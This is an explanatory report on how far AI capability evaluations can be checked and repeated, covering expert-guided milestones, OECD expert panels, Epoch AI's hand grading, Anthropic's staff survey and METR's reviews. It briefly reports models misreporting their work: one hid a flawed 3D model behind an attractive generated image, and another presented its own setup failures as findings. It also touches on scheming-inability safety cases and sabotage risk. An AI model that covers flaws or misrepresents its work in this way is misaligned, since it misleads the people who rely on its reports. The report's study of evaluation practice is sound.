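| Follow clues through a set of folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Work out quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Find who gave no gift in a gift exchange | 48% | 32% | 40% | 1.7% |
| Modify a program, run it, modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
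| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which chance could explain, since 100 runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The misses on the first two tasks in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

Milestones tend to underestimate a model's success rate because they cover only one route to the solution. A model can do the steps in another order, skip one, or guess an intermediate answer. On one math problem, the designers expected the model to work in kilometers per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each step depends on the last, so the problem is probably worse for open-ended work such as fixing a large program, where a model could reasonably start with any of several bugs.

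The estimate also depends on the starting state. On the program-modifying task, only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When the second milestone started from those solutions, the combined estimate was 0.1%, against a true rate of 1% under strict grading. When the same team started it from a human-written solution, as Phuong and colleagues had done, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Both starting points are defensible, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

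Expert best-of-N did much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. On the doubling task, for example, the model almost always succeeded, but the method put its chances at 0.4%. The method counts every step as at least one bit, even when the expert accepts the model's first attempt, so eight such steps in a row give a probability of (1/2)⁸, which is 1/256, or about 0.4%.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion from bits to success rates could repair this. If an easy task takes 2 bits of expert help and a hard one takes 10, adding eight trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing a short message, raises its total to 10 bits but leaves it just as easy. The two tasks then have the same score but very different success rates. A different formula for counting bits might shrink the problem, but they don't expect one to remove it. The method requires the share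 of the model's attempts at each step that would make progress, and the position of the first good attempt is weak evidence of that share.

The same team proposed having the expert count how many of the ten attempts at each step would make progress, and using that share as the step's success rate. The results came within ten percentage points of the strictly graded rate on eight of the ten tasks. But the expert has to judge all ten attempts instead of stopping at the first good one, and the method assumes that a model never recovers from an attempt the expert rejects.

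The experiment is small, and nobody reported a second expert's choices on the same runs. Phuong and colleagues designed their methods for success rates too low to observe, but nine of the ten tasks had strictly graded success rates of 20% or more, so the size of the error at a rate of 1 in 1,000 is unknown. Both methods usually gave estimates that were too low, which is worrying because a safety tester wants an upper limit.

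The experiment also has a small reproducibility problem. The team reported 16 attempts per step in the paper and 10 in an earlier write-up, with identical results for every task. The difference probably matters little, because the measured amount of expert help depends only on the position of the chosen attempt, but it would matter at a step where the first good attempt came eleventh or later.

### Deciding which failures count

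Testers also have to decide what a failure means when no expert is helping the model. In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published guidelines that sort failures by whether more work on the system would easily fix them.

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal that a little extra training would remove. The tester should repair it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from there, or count the run as a success.
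- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The tester should try to improve the system on practice tasks, but must leave any such failures in the final test alone.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. The tester may treat this as spurious, or work on it during practice and leave what remains.

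The difference between a spurious failure and a tradeoff can be small. Giving up on the task with plenty of budget left is listed as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach is listed as a tradeoff.

Suppose a model passes 4 of 20 runs, fails 10 through bad reasoning and abandons the other 6 early. A tester who treats the 6 as real failures reports a 20% pass rate. One who treats them as spurious and counts them as successes reports 50%. One who fixes the problem and reruns them might report about 29%, if the reruns pass as often as the other 14 runs. The guidelines allow either of the last two approaches.

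METR also recommends that testers record why each failed run failed, so that a third party can check the explanations against the transcripts. Testers must not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, which suits a test meant to find out how dangerous a system could become. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

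### Later reports: one success in up to 200 attempts, then a verdict

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines the critical capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For the cybersecurity part of the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Experts then reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached the critical level.

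This score is easier to understand than a count of bits, but it depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. At 95% confidence, 10 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, and 200 rule out rates above 1.5%.

The experts applied their judgment after the runs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older set, but used an unintended shortcut on two of them. The experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted both as solved. This was a sensible, cautious choice, and Google DeepMind disclosed it, so a reader who disagrees can use 9 of 12 instead. The model solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer, harder set, and the experts decided that it was still below the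 critical level.

In its September 2025 update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described adding "holistic assessments" to the tests that give early warning of a dangerous capability. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon included such assessments of how far AI had automated the company's own research and of the risk of losing control of its models. The company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching several important thresholds. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies increasingly run many tests and then decide how things look, which he says works only if those in charge take safety seriously. He often had no way to tell what the reported scores meant.

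Six outside reviewers had a similar problem with a 2025 *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the test tasks, but according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they had no access to any supporting risk analysis and only limited contact with the company. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company labeled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument. They could have rerun the tests on any model available to them, but they could not trace how the company had reached its judgment about this premise.

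### What a log would need

An expert-guided test is unusually easy to document, because every judgment is a choice from a short list. A useful log would contain:

- the model version and settings, and the state from which each step began, including whether a person wrote it;
- every attempt shown to the expert, in order, since the rejected ones determine the cost;
- the attempt chosen, who chose it and when;
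- the reason for the choice, and for passing over each attempt above it;
- any hint, word for word, because the formula counts only positions, so an expert who types a decisive clue and then accepts the first attempt appears to have given one bit of help;
- every run that failed despite the expert's help. Højmark and colleagues left such runs out of their averages because the formula would assign them infinite help, and leaving them out makes a model look better than it was;
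- every failure that the testers repaired or excused, with the transcript.

With such a log, a second expert could go through the same lists without seeing the first expert's choices. That would measure *inter-rater agreement* (how often independent judges give an item the same rating) and show which step contributes most to the estimate.

Having a second expert choose from the logged attempts would not give a complete second estimate. If that expert had chosen a different attempt, the model would have continued from there and produced new attempts that are not in the log. With three steps and ten attempts at each, covering every possible path takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 attempts, and the log contains 30. Only someone who can still run the same version of the model can generate the others.

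## Expert ratings and hand grading of AI by the OECD and Epoch AI

In expert best-of-N, the expert's choices went into a formula, but in some assessments the expert's opinion of the AI is itself the measurement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Both assessments are hard for an outsider to repeat, even though neither involved an unreleased system.

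### Rating a system that nobody had built

The OECD wanted governments to know how AI compares with human skills when they plan education and employment policy. Computer scientists had many benchmarks, but most covered narrow tasks and many did not allow a comparison with people. The OECD's project, AI and the Future of Skills, therefore started from tests that people take. In a 2016 pilot, computer scientists spent two days going through the 113 questions of the Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD's test of adults' literacy and numeracy. They judged whether AI could solve each question, answering Yes, No or Maybe.

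Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods, write that the experts had to imagine a development team that received detailed information about the questions, one year and $1 million, and that used only existing techniques. The experts rated the AI system this team would build. Because that system did not exist, nobody could check an answer by running it.

When the project repeated the exercise in 2021, it became clear that the experts had been imagining different systems. Some judged whether AI could answer this particular set of questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broad ability and asked whether AI had that ability. Two experts who agree completely about what AI can do could therefore rate the same question differently. On a hypothetical question about reading a bus timetable, one might answer Yes because a team could train a system on timetables,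 and the other No because that system would fail on the next unfamiliar table. Some experts also thought $1 million was an unrealistic budget for a commercial project.

The project revised its instructions for later rounds, which covered science questions from PISA (the OECD's test of 15-year-olds) and practical tasks from occupational exams. It gave the experts a document that explained what each test measured and how graders scored it, with example questions. For the science test, it asked them to describe and then rate one AI system that could handle all the questions. For the occupational tasks, it dropped the budget and allowed any amount of development with established techniques. Baret and colleagues report that experts understood the task better after these changes, though they still needed group discussions to clear up misunderstandings.

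They also replaced Yes, No and Maybe with a scale. The new question was "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?", with a "Don't know" option. Experts consulted by the project liked the scale because it captured capability and confidence in one answer, but this means that an expert who chooses the midpoint may believe the system would succeed about half the time, or may have no idea whether it would succeed. The project also collected written reasons for the ratings, which help to distinguish these two cases.

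### When does a panel agree?

A core group of 10 to 15 experts made most of the ratings. The project mainly used two rules to combine their answers into one. The simple majority rule requires more than half of the experts to give the same rating, and the stricter rule requires two-thirds of them to do so.

In a panel of 11, a simple majority takes six experts and the stricter rule takes eight. If six say Yes and five say No, the panel's answer under a simple majority is that AI can solve the question, but under the stricter rule it has no answer. If one expert then switches from Yes to No, the simple-majority result reverses. If five say Yes, four say No and two say Maybe, no rating has a majority, but an analyst who sets the Maybes aside gets a Yes by five to four. An outsider who has the individual ratings can try all of these rules, which is the easiest form of the Vary check.

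The OECD also looked at how many questions in each assessment drew more than 20% uncertain ratings. This measure depends on panel size, because three unsure experts put a question over the threshold in a panel of 11 (27%) but not in a panel of 15 (exactly 20%).

Majorities can hide weak agreement, so the project also calculated *kappa*, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two experts each rate 100 questions and each says Yes to 80. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would still say Yes on about 64 questions and No on about 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 74, then

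kappa = (74 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.19.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These two experts agree on three-quarters of the questions, but their kappa is close to zero. Baret and colleagues report that kappa was generally low across the project's studies. Agreement on literacy questions rose between the pilot and the later rounds, but agreement on numeracy questions did not.

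They suggest two causes besides the unclear instructions. Specialists in language processing may not know the latest work on computer vision and so underrate AI on questions with pictures. Experts also tended to base their ratings on the benchmark results they happened to know, and nobody can follow thousands of benchmarks.

### The ratings and the meeting gave different answers

The project used a modified Delphi method. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own, often over several rounds. The OECD added a three-hour online meeting after the survey so that experts could share research the others had missed, then invited them to change their ratings.

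Many experts said during the meeting how they would now answer differently, but the survey was long and none of them filled it in again. The written numbers therefore reflect what the experts thought before they heard one another, and they gave their final views only orally.

On the 2021 numeracy questions, the ratings and the discussion supported different conclusions. The experts' ratings differed on whether AI could solve the questions, but their written reasons and discussion showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. Baret and colleagues trust the discussion more, and they are probably right, since much of the disagreement came from different readings of the instructions. But a reader can recount the ratings from the spreadsheet, whereas checking the agreement means relying on the project team's summary of a three-hour discussion. Rerun and Vary work on the ratings, which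 are probably the less trustworthy evidence.

### A second panel, recruited through the first

For the science test, the OECD took the rare step of putting the same questions to a larger, new group. Finding participants was hard. The team listed 170 computer scientists, including 119 recommended by the core experts, and also recruited graduate students.

| Group | Approached | Answered the first email | Completed the survey |
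|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the core experts | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Found by the project team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | not recorded | 19 | 15 |

The team offered each student €250. It split the 44 experienced scientists who had answered into four groups of 11 and offered them €800, co-authorship of a report, both, or nothing. The combined offer worked best. More than half of those offered only the money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

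Baret and colleagues conclude that a small group gives similar overall results to a large one. This is useful evidence of a kind that few capability assessments have, but two features of the new group weaken it. The core experts recommended 13 of its 18 experienced scientists, so the two panels may share a professional circle and its opinions. The other 15 of the 33 respondents were graduate students.

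Two panels can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about many individual questions. If each panel decides that AI can answer 60 out of 100 questions, as few as 20 questions could be on both lists. That may not matter for a statement such as "AI can pass most of this test", but it matters a great deal to a teacher who wants to know which skills AI has.

Both panels probably lacked people with inside knowledge of the strongest systems. Industry experts were often uncomfortable taking part because they were bound by business secrecy, and the project team thought they might need larger payments than academics. Weighting experts by their past accuracy to correct for uneven knowledge was also impractical, since good test questions are hard to find and the testing may deter experts.

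### From opinions to benchmarks

The OECD compared the experts' science ratings with the performance of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A real system's answers are the closest thing to an answer key for such ratings, but they only show that the experts were wrong when the system solves a question that most of them thought AI could not. If GPT-3.5 fails a question that the experts thought AI could solve, they may still be right, because they were rating a system designed for the test and GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model that nobody had prepared for it.

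The comparison between rounds has a similar weakness. In the 2016 pilot, experts predicted AI's abilities five years ahead, and the project could compare those predictions with the 2021 ratings. But the 2021 ratings are also opinions, so a good match could mean either that the 2016 panel forecast well or that an overlapping group of experts kept the same views.

By then the project had concluded that expert ratings were too costly to collect every two to five years and too inconsistent to be the main measure. It turned to benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluations, partly because the experts kept citing these results to justify their ratings. A rating based on a published benchmark is a second-hand summary of the benchmark, which is easier to check directly.

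The project now needed judgments about which benchmarks measure a skill well, so raters scored benchmarks and evaluation campaigns on their validity, consistency and fairness, and the OECD measured how far the raters agreed. Experts also helped write scales of AI capability. The OECD's resulting AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, place AI on a five-level scale in each of nine areas, including language, vision and problem solving, so that policymakers can compare AI with human abilities without reading hundreds of benchmark results. Outsiders can look up the evidence behind a level, which they could not do with an expert's private impression, but they still have to accept someone's view of how a set of narrow scores adds up to a level.

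### Epoch AI grades the models on its own work

Epoch AI runs an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, but its researchers doubted that such scores show whether AI can do a job. In February 2026 one of them, Anson Ho, tried to get AI agents to do his work, and they failed every task. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho described the approach as "subjective AI evaluation on realistic tasks" and argued that researchers should do more of it.

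Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt per task, and no human help.

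In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI models' work against the criteria that Epoch AI would use for an employee. A model's score is the share of the criteria its work met, and 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from a person.

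In the November round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but the two are level on Epoch AI's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on the work tasks.

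GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 65% also equals its predecessor's score in October. The equal scores would indicate a month without progress only if the tasks, criteria and graders all stayed the same.

### How strict is "none"?

The finding that no model passed any task depends on the rule that a model must meet every criterion to pass. If a model meets each of a task's 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). A grader who wrongly rejects 1 criterion in 50 will fail flawless work on the same task about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). The best test of the rule would be to mix employees' own work in with the models', without telling graders which is which, and see how often it scores 100%.

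The rating of the same work also depends on the standard chosen. Hong found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not that of an employee, when they analyzed a data center.

Epoch AI also removes tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test meant to find what remains for people to do, but it helps to explain why no model passed any task. Adding one task scored at 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68% and the number of passes from zero to one.

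Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, had criticized three other tests of professional work for using well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. Epoch AI designed its tasks to be messier, which makes them harder to grade consistently.

### How much of 17 points could come from the grader?

Anyone with the logs could catch some of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs failed to return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Other failures are a matter of style. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch AI designer made a clean, simple one. Most people would probably prefer the designer's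 chart, but they might disagree about how many criteria Fable 5.1's chart failed.

METR's coding graders give a rough idea of the possible disagreement, since their scores correlated at about 0.9 among people who knew the code and 0.5 to 0.6 among outsiders. If scores for different pieces of work have a standard deviation of s points, and two graders are equally strict on average, the difference between their scores for one piece has a standard deviation of

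s × √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between them. Take s = 20 as an illustration, and suppose that a second person regrades everything that two models produced on 11 tasks.

| | Graders who know the work well (r = 0.9) | Outside graders (r = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference on one piece of work | 9 points | 19 points |
| Typical change in one model's average | 2.7 points | 5.7 points |
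| Typical change in the gap between two models | 3.8 points | 8.1 points |

With insiders as graders, a 17-point gap would usually fall between 13 and 21 points on a second grading. With outsiders, it would usually fall between 9 and 25 points, and it would disappear about one time in fifty. Having only one attempt per task adds more noise. If a model's score on the same task varies by 15 points from one attempt to the next, new attempts alone would typically move the gap by about 6 points.

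Fable 5.2 probably did better work by Epoch AI's standard, but the size of its lead is much less certain. A 5-point gap in the same test would mean little. The calculation treats disagreements between graders as random, so they partly cancel over 11 tasks, but a consistent preference would not cancel. If each task had 20 criteria, for example, a 17-point lead would be a difference of between three and four criteria. If one grader strongly favors brevity and another completeness, and the two models differ in that respect, changing the grader could remove most of the lead on every task.

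Knowing which model produced the work can have a similar effect, since a grader may expect more from one company's model. Hong and colleagues do not name the graders in their October summary or mention whether the graders worked blind. They publish average scores, a chart of the results by area and a few examples of good and bad work. A reader can learn from these what kinds of mistakes models make, but cannot recalculate an average or regrade a task.

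### Replacing the human graders with AI

An AI grader would apply the same instructions every time, and anyone could rerun it. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance projects, shows how much accuracy this would sacrifice. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%.

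The team then tried AI judges. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, these gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scores of nearly 19% and 21%, which were almost three times and about two and a half times too high, respectively. They ranked the models correctly, but their scores would have badly overstated how much freelance work AI can do. Judging a delivery properly requires opening the files in professional software and using it well, which AI agents are weak at. GPT-5.5 had covered up a flawed 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge had to open the model to notice.

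In Hong's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another obstacle to using AI graders. An AI grader would make Epoch AI's test easy to rerun but would probably reward the wrong things.

### Public models, private standards

In the freelance test, a second evaluator can at least look at the work the professional delivered. Epoch AI's standard is what its managers expect of a good employee, which written criteria capture only partly. "The chart communicates the main point clearly" is a reasonable criterion, but two people must have similar ideas of clarity to apply it the same way. Epoch AI's staff develop these ideas by working together and having their drafts corrected.

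An outsider grading the same work would have to infer the standard from the criteria and examples. The models had to do this too, and Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things the models did badly. A person would presumably learn faster, but if the outsider's scores differed from Epoch AI's, it would be hard to tell whether the outsider had misunderstood the standard or Epoch AI's graders had applied it unevenly. Epoch AI could check its graders' consistency by having two people on its staff grade the same work separately, which would not require publishing any confidential tasks.

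Another organization could usefully copy the design and test the same models on its own work, but that would answer a different question. A law firm and a research group can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

Public access to a model can also end. The Decoder reports that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 freelance projects for Claude Fable 5 when the US government restricted access to it. Its score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. Its score on all 240 would have been 14.6% if it had failed the other 22 projects and 23.8% if it had passed them all. The Center for AI Safety's page gives 15.8%, which matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators may have graded the remaining projects later and found three more successes.

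## Anthropic's February 2026 risk report: a staff survey as evidence

Epoch AI's staff graded AI models on whether they could do Epoch AI's work. Anthropic asked its own staff a similar question about its research, and the answer affected which safety measures the company had to take. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, a model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". For such a model, the company must set out the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

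Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. A model that fails at tasks any entry-level researcher can do cannot replace one, but a model that passes may still be unable to, because the job includes much that the tests omit. By February 2026 the scores were too high to rule the threshold out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. When asked to speed up a program, the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up takes an expert about 40 hours.

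Anthropic also looked at how its staff used the model and found that it failed many research tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. But the company based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

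Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

The result depends on how one treats those five people:

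| Treatment of the five | Respondents who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep their first answers | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Use the follow-up conversations, as Anthropic did | 0 of 16 |
| Use the follow-ups, but keep the first answer of one person who never directly revised it | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Only METR's later review disclosed the person in the last row. An outsider can reproduce the count of 5 of 16 from the published answers, but reproducing the revised count of 0 requires the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic has only summarized. The follow-up covered only these five people, so it could lower the count but not raise it, and it would have missed anyone among the other eleven who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

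Anthropic may not have needed zero Yes answers to reach its conclusion. It had set no cut-off in advance, and it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. Five people saying Yes about their own fields might not have met that expectation. The follow-ups may therefore have changed how certain the conclusion looked more than the conclusion itself.

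Anthropic also had to judge whom to survey. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of AI, but Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles in this one. It explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic called this more modest than earlier results, but the change in respondents could explain the difference.

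Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the survey in one table row, which gives the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". The row omits the original split in responses and the follow-ups, although the report refers readers to the system card. It adds that respondents drew partly on their use of earlier versions of the model, which outsiders never had. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

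### What METR could see

METR reviewed this part of the risk report using information that the report's readers did not have, and published its findings in May 2026. Anthropic gave METR the list of survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report, and some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also used material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of another report.

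The survey's most serious problem, visible only in the question list, was that its answer options did not distinguish between probabilities below 50%. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded the same result as if all had put it at 1%, though only the 1% estimates would come close to supporting a "very low" risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

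METR also thought the survey's wording could have nudged people toward answers that made the model look weaker. The title mentioned ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels, and the introduction described the survey as a main input to the decision on that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording, the small sample and the follow-up conversations as minor issues. It had no reason to think anyone had pressed the five respondents hard in those conversations, but it too had seen only summaries of them.

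The small size of the sample may deserve more weight than METR gave it. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said No, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about one in six of the staff disagreeing.

METR had two larger objections to the argument built on the survey. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every dangerous field, without arguing that it would be automated before research in the other fields. Second, a model can be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, AI progress could speed up enormously.

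METR rated the main claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Significant issues | Yes |
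| The risk would also be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion but was unsure about the step that connects them.

### One missing answer, two reviews

One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person's response as a No, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published summary inaccurate and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

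Anthropic replaced a recorded answer with its own reading of what the respondent meant, and the published result did not show this. That reading may well have been correct, but an outsider could not have found the substitution because it happened in private correspondence.

METR also noticed that the survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger. The omission matters because a better scaffold had more than doubled the model's speed-up on one task.

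METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it wrote two versions of the review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on April 27, 2026. The updated version assumes the corrections and drops the two issues. METR had done the same in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). On its page about the new review, METR recommends the original, which is sensible because that version documents what Anthropic had published and shows what the review changed.

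Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the reviews for sensitive information before publication and redacted nothing. It could also veto publication, a right METR hoped to remove from future arrangements. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed if no review had appeared.

### The conclusion survives on other evidence

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. The private material from Anthropic also pointed toward low risk, but METR did not consider it enough without the outside evidence.

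METR accepted the finding but judged the published evidence for it inadequate. That criticism does not imply that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but it is a reason for caution about the next survey of this kind.

The agreement is a weaker defense of Anthropic's method because the company had to decide in February, before it could draw on months of uneventful public use. METR's own tests also involve judgment, and the range around its time horizon for Opus 4.6 extends beyond a working week. The lack of alarming reports is also better evidence about what the public did with the model than about what Anthropic's researchers could do with it.

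Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", but it had some protection if its conclusion was wrong. Before the survey, it had promised to write a sabotage report, which crossing the threshold would require, for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made this promise so that it would not have to rely on subjective assessments to comply with its policy, and it kept the promise for Opus 4.6.

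### Developers who thought they were faster

METR doubted that the respondents could judge AI's effect on their work, and it had measured how wrong such judgments can be. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

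| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not apply to all software work or to later models.

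The trial casts doubt on the productivity figures in Anthropic's survey. If its staff overestimated by the same ratio (119/80, or about 1.5), the median doubling they reported would really be a gain of about a third. This is a rough illustration, since Anthropic's staff had a much better model and more practice with AI.

The trial is harder to apply to the question about replacing a researcher. The developers thought AI helped them more than it did. If employees made the same mistake, they would overrate the model, so the survey would overstate the risk and Anthropic's conclusion would be more likely to hold. METR did not claim that the error ran in a particular direction. It was especially skeptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools. The survey's wording and the one-sided follow-ups would push the answers toward lower risk,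 and nobody knows whether that effect was larger than any overrating.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI had begun to help, but METR (2026) considers them unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger.

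The trial needed developers who would do half their work without AI, and fewer were willing to. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on eight of a developer's tasks and 80% on two others of the same length, the true average saving is 24%, but the trial will measure only 10% if the developer holds back those two. Some developers also worked on other things while AI agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

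METR published the data from both trials, so others could reanalyze them, though no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median gain in value was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, depending on how METR phrased the question.

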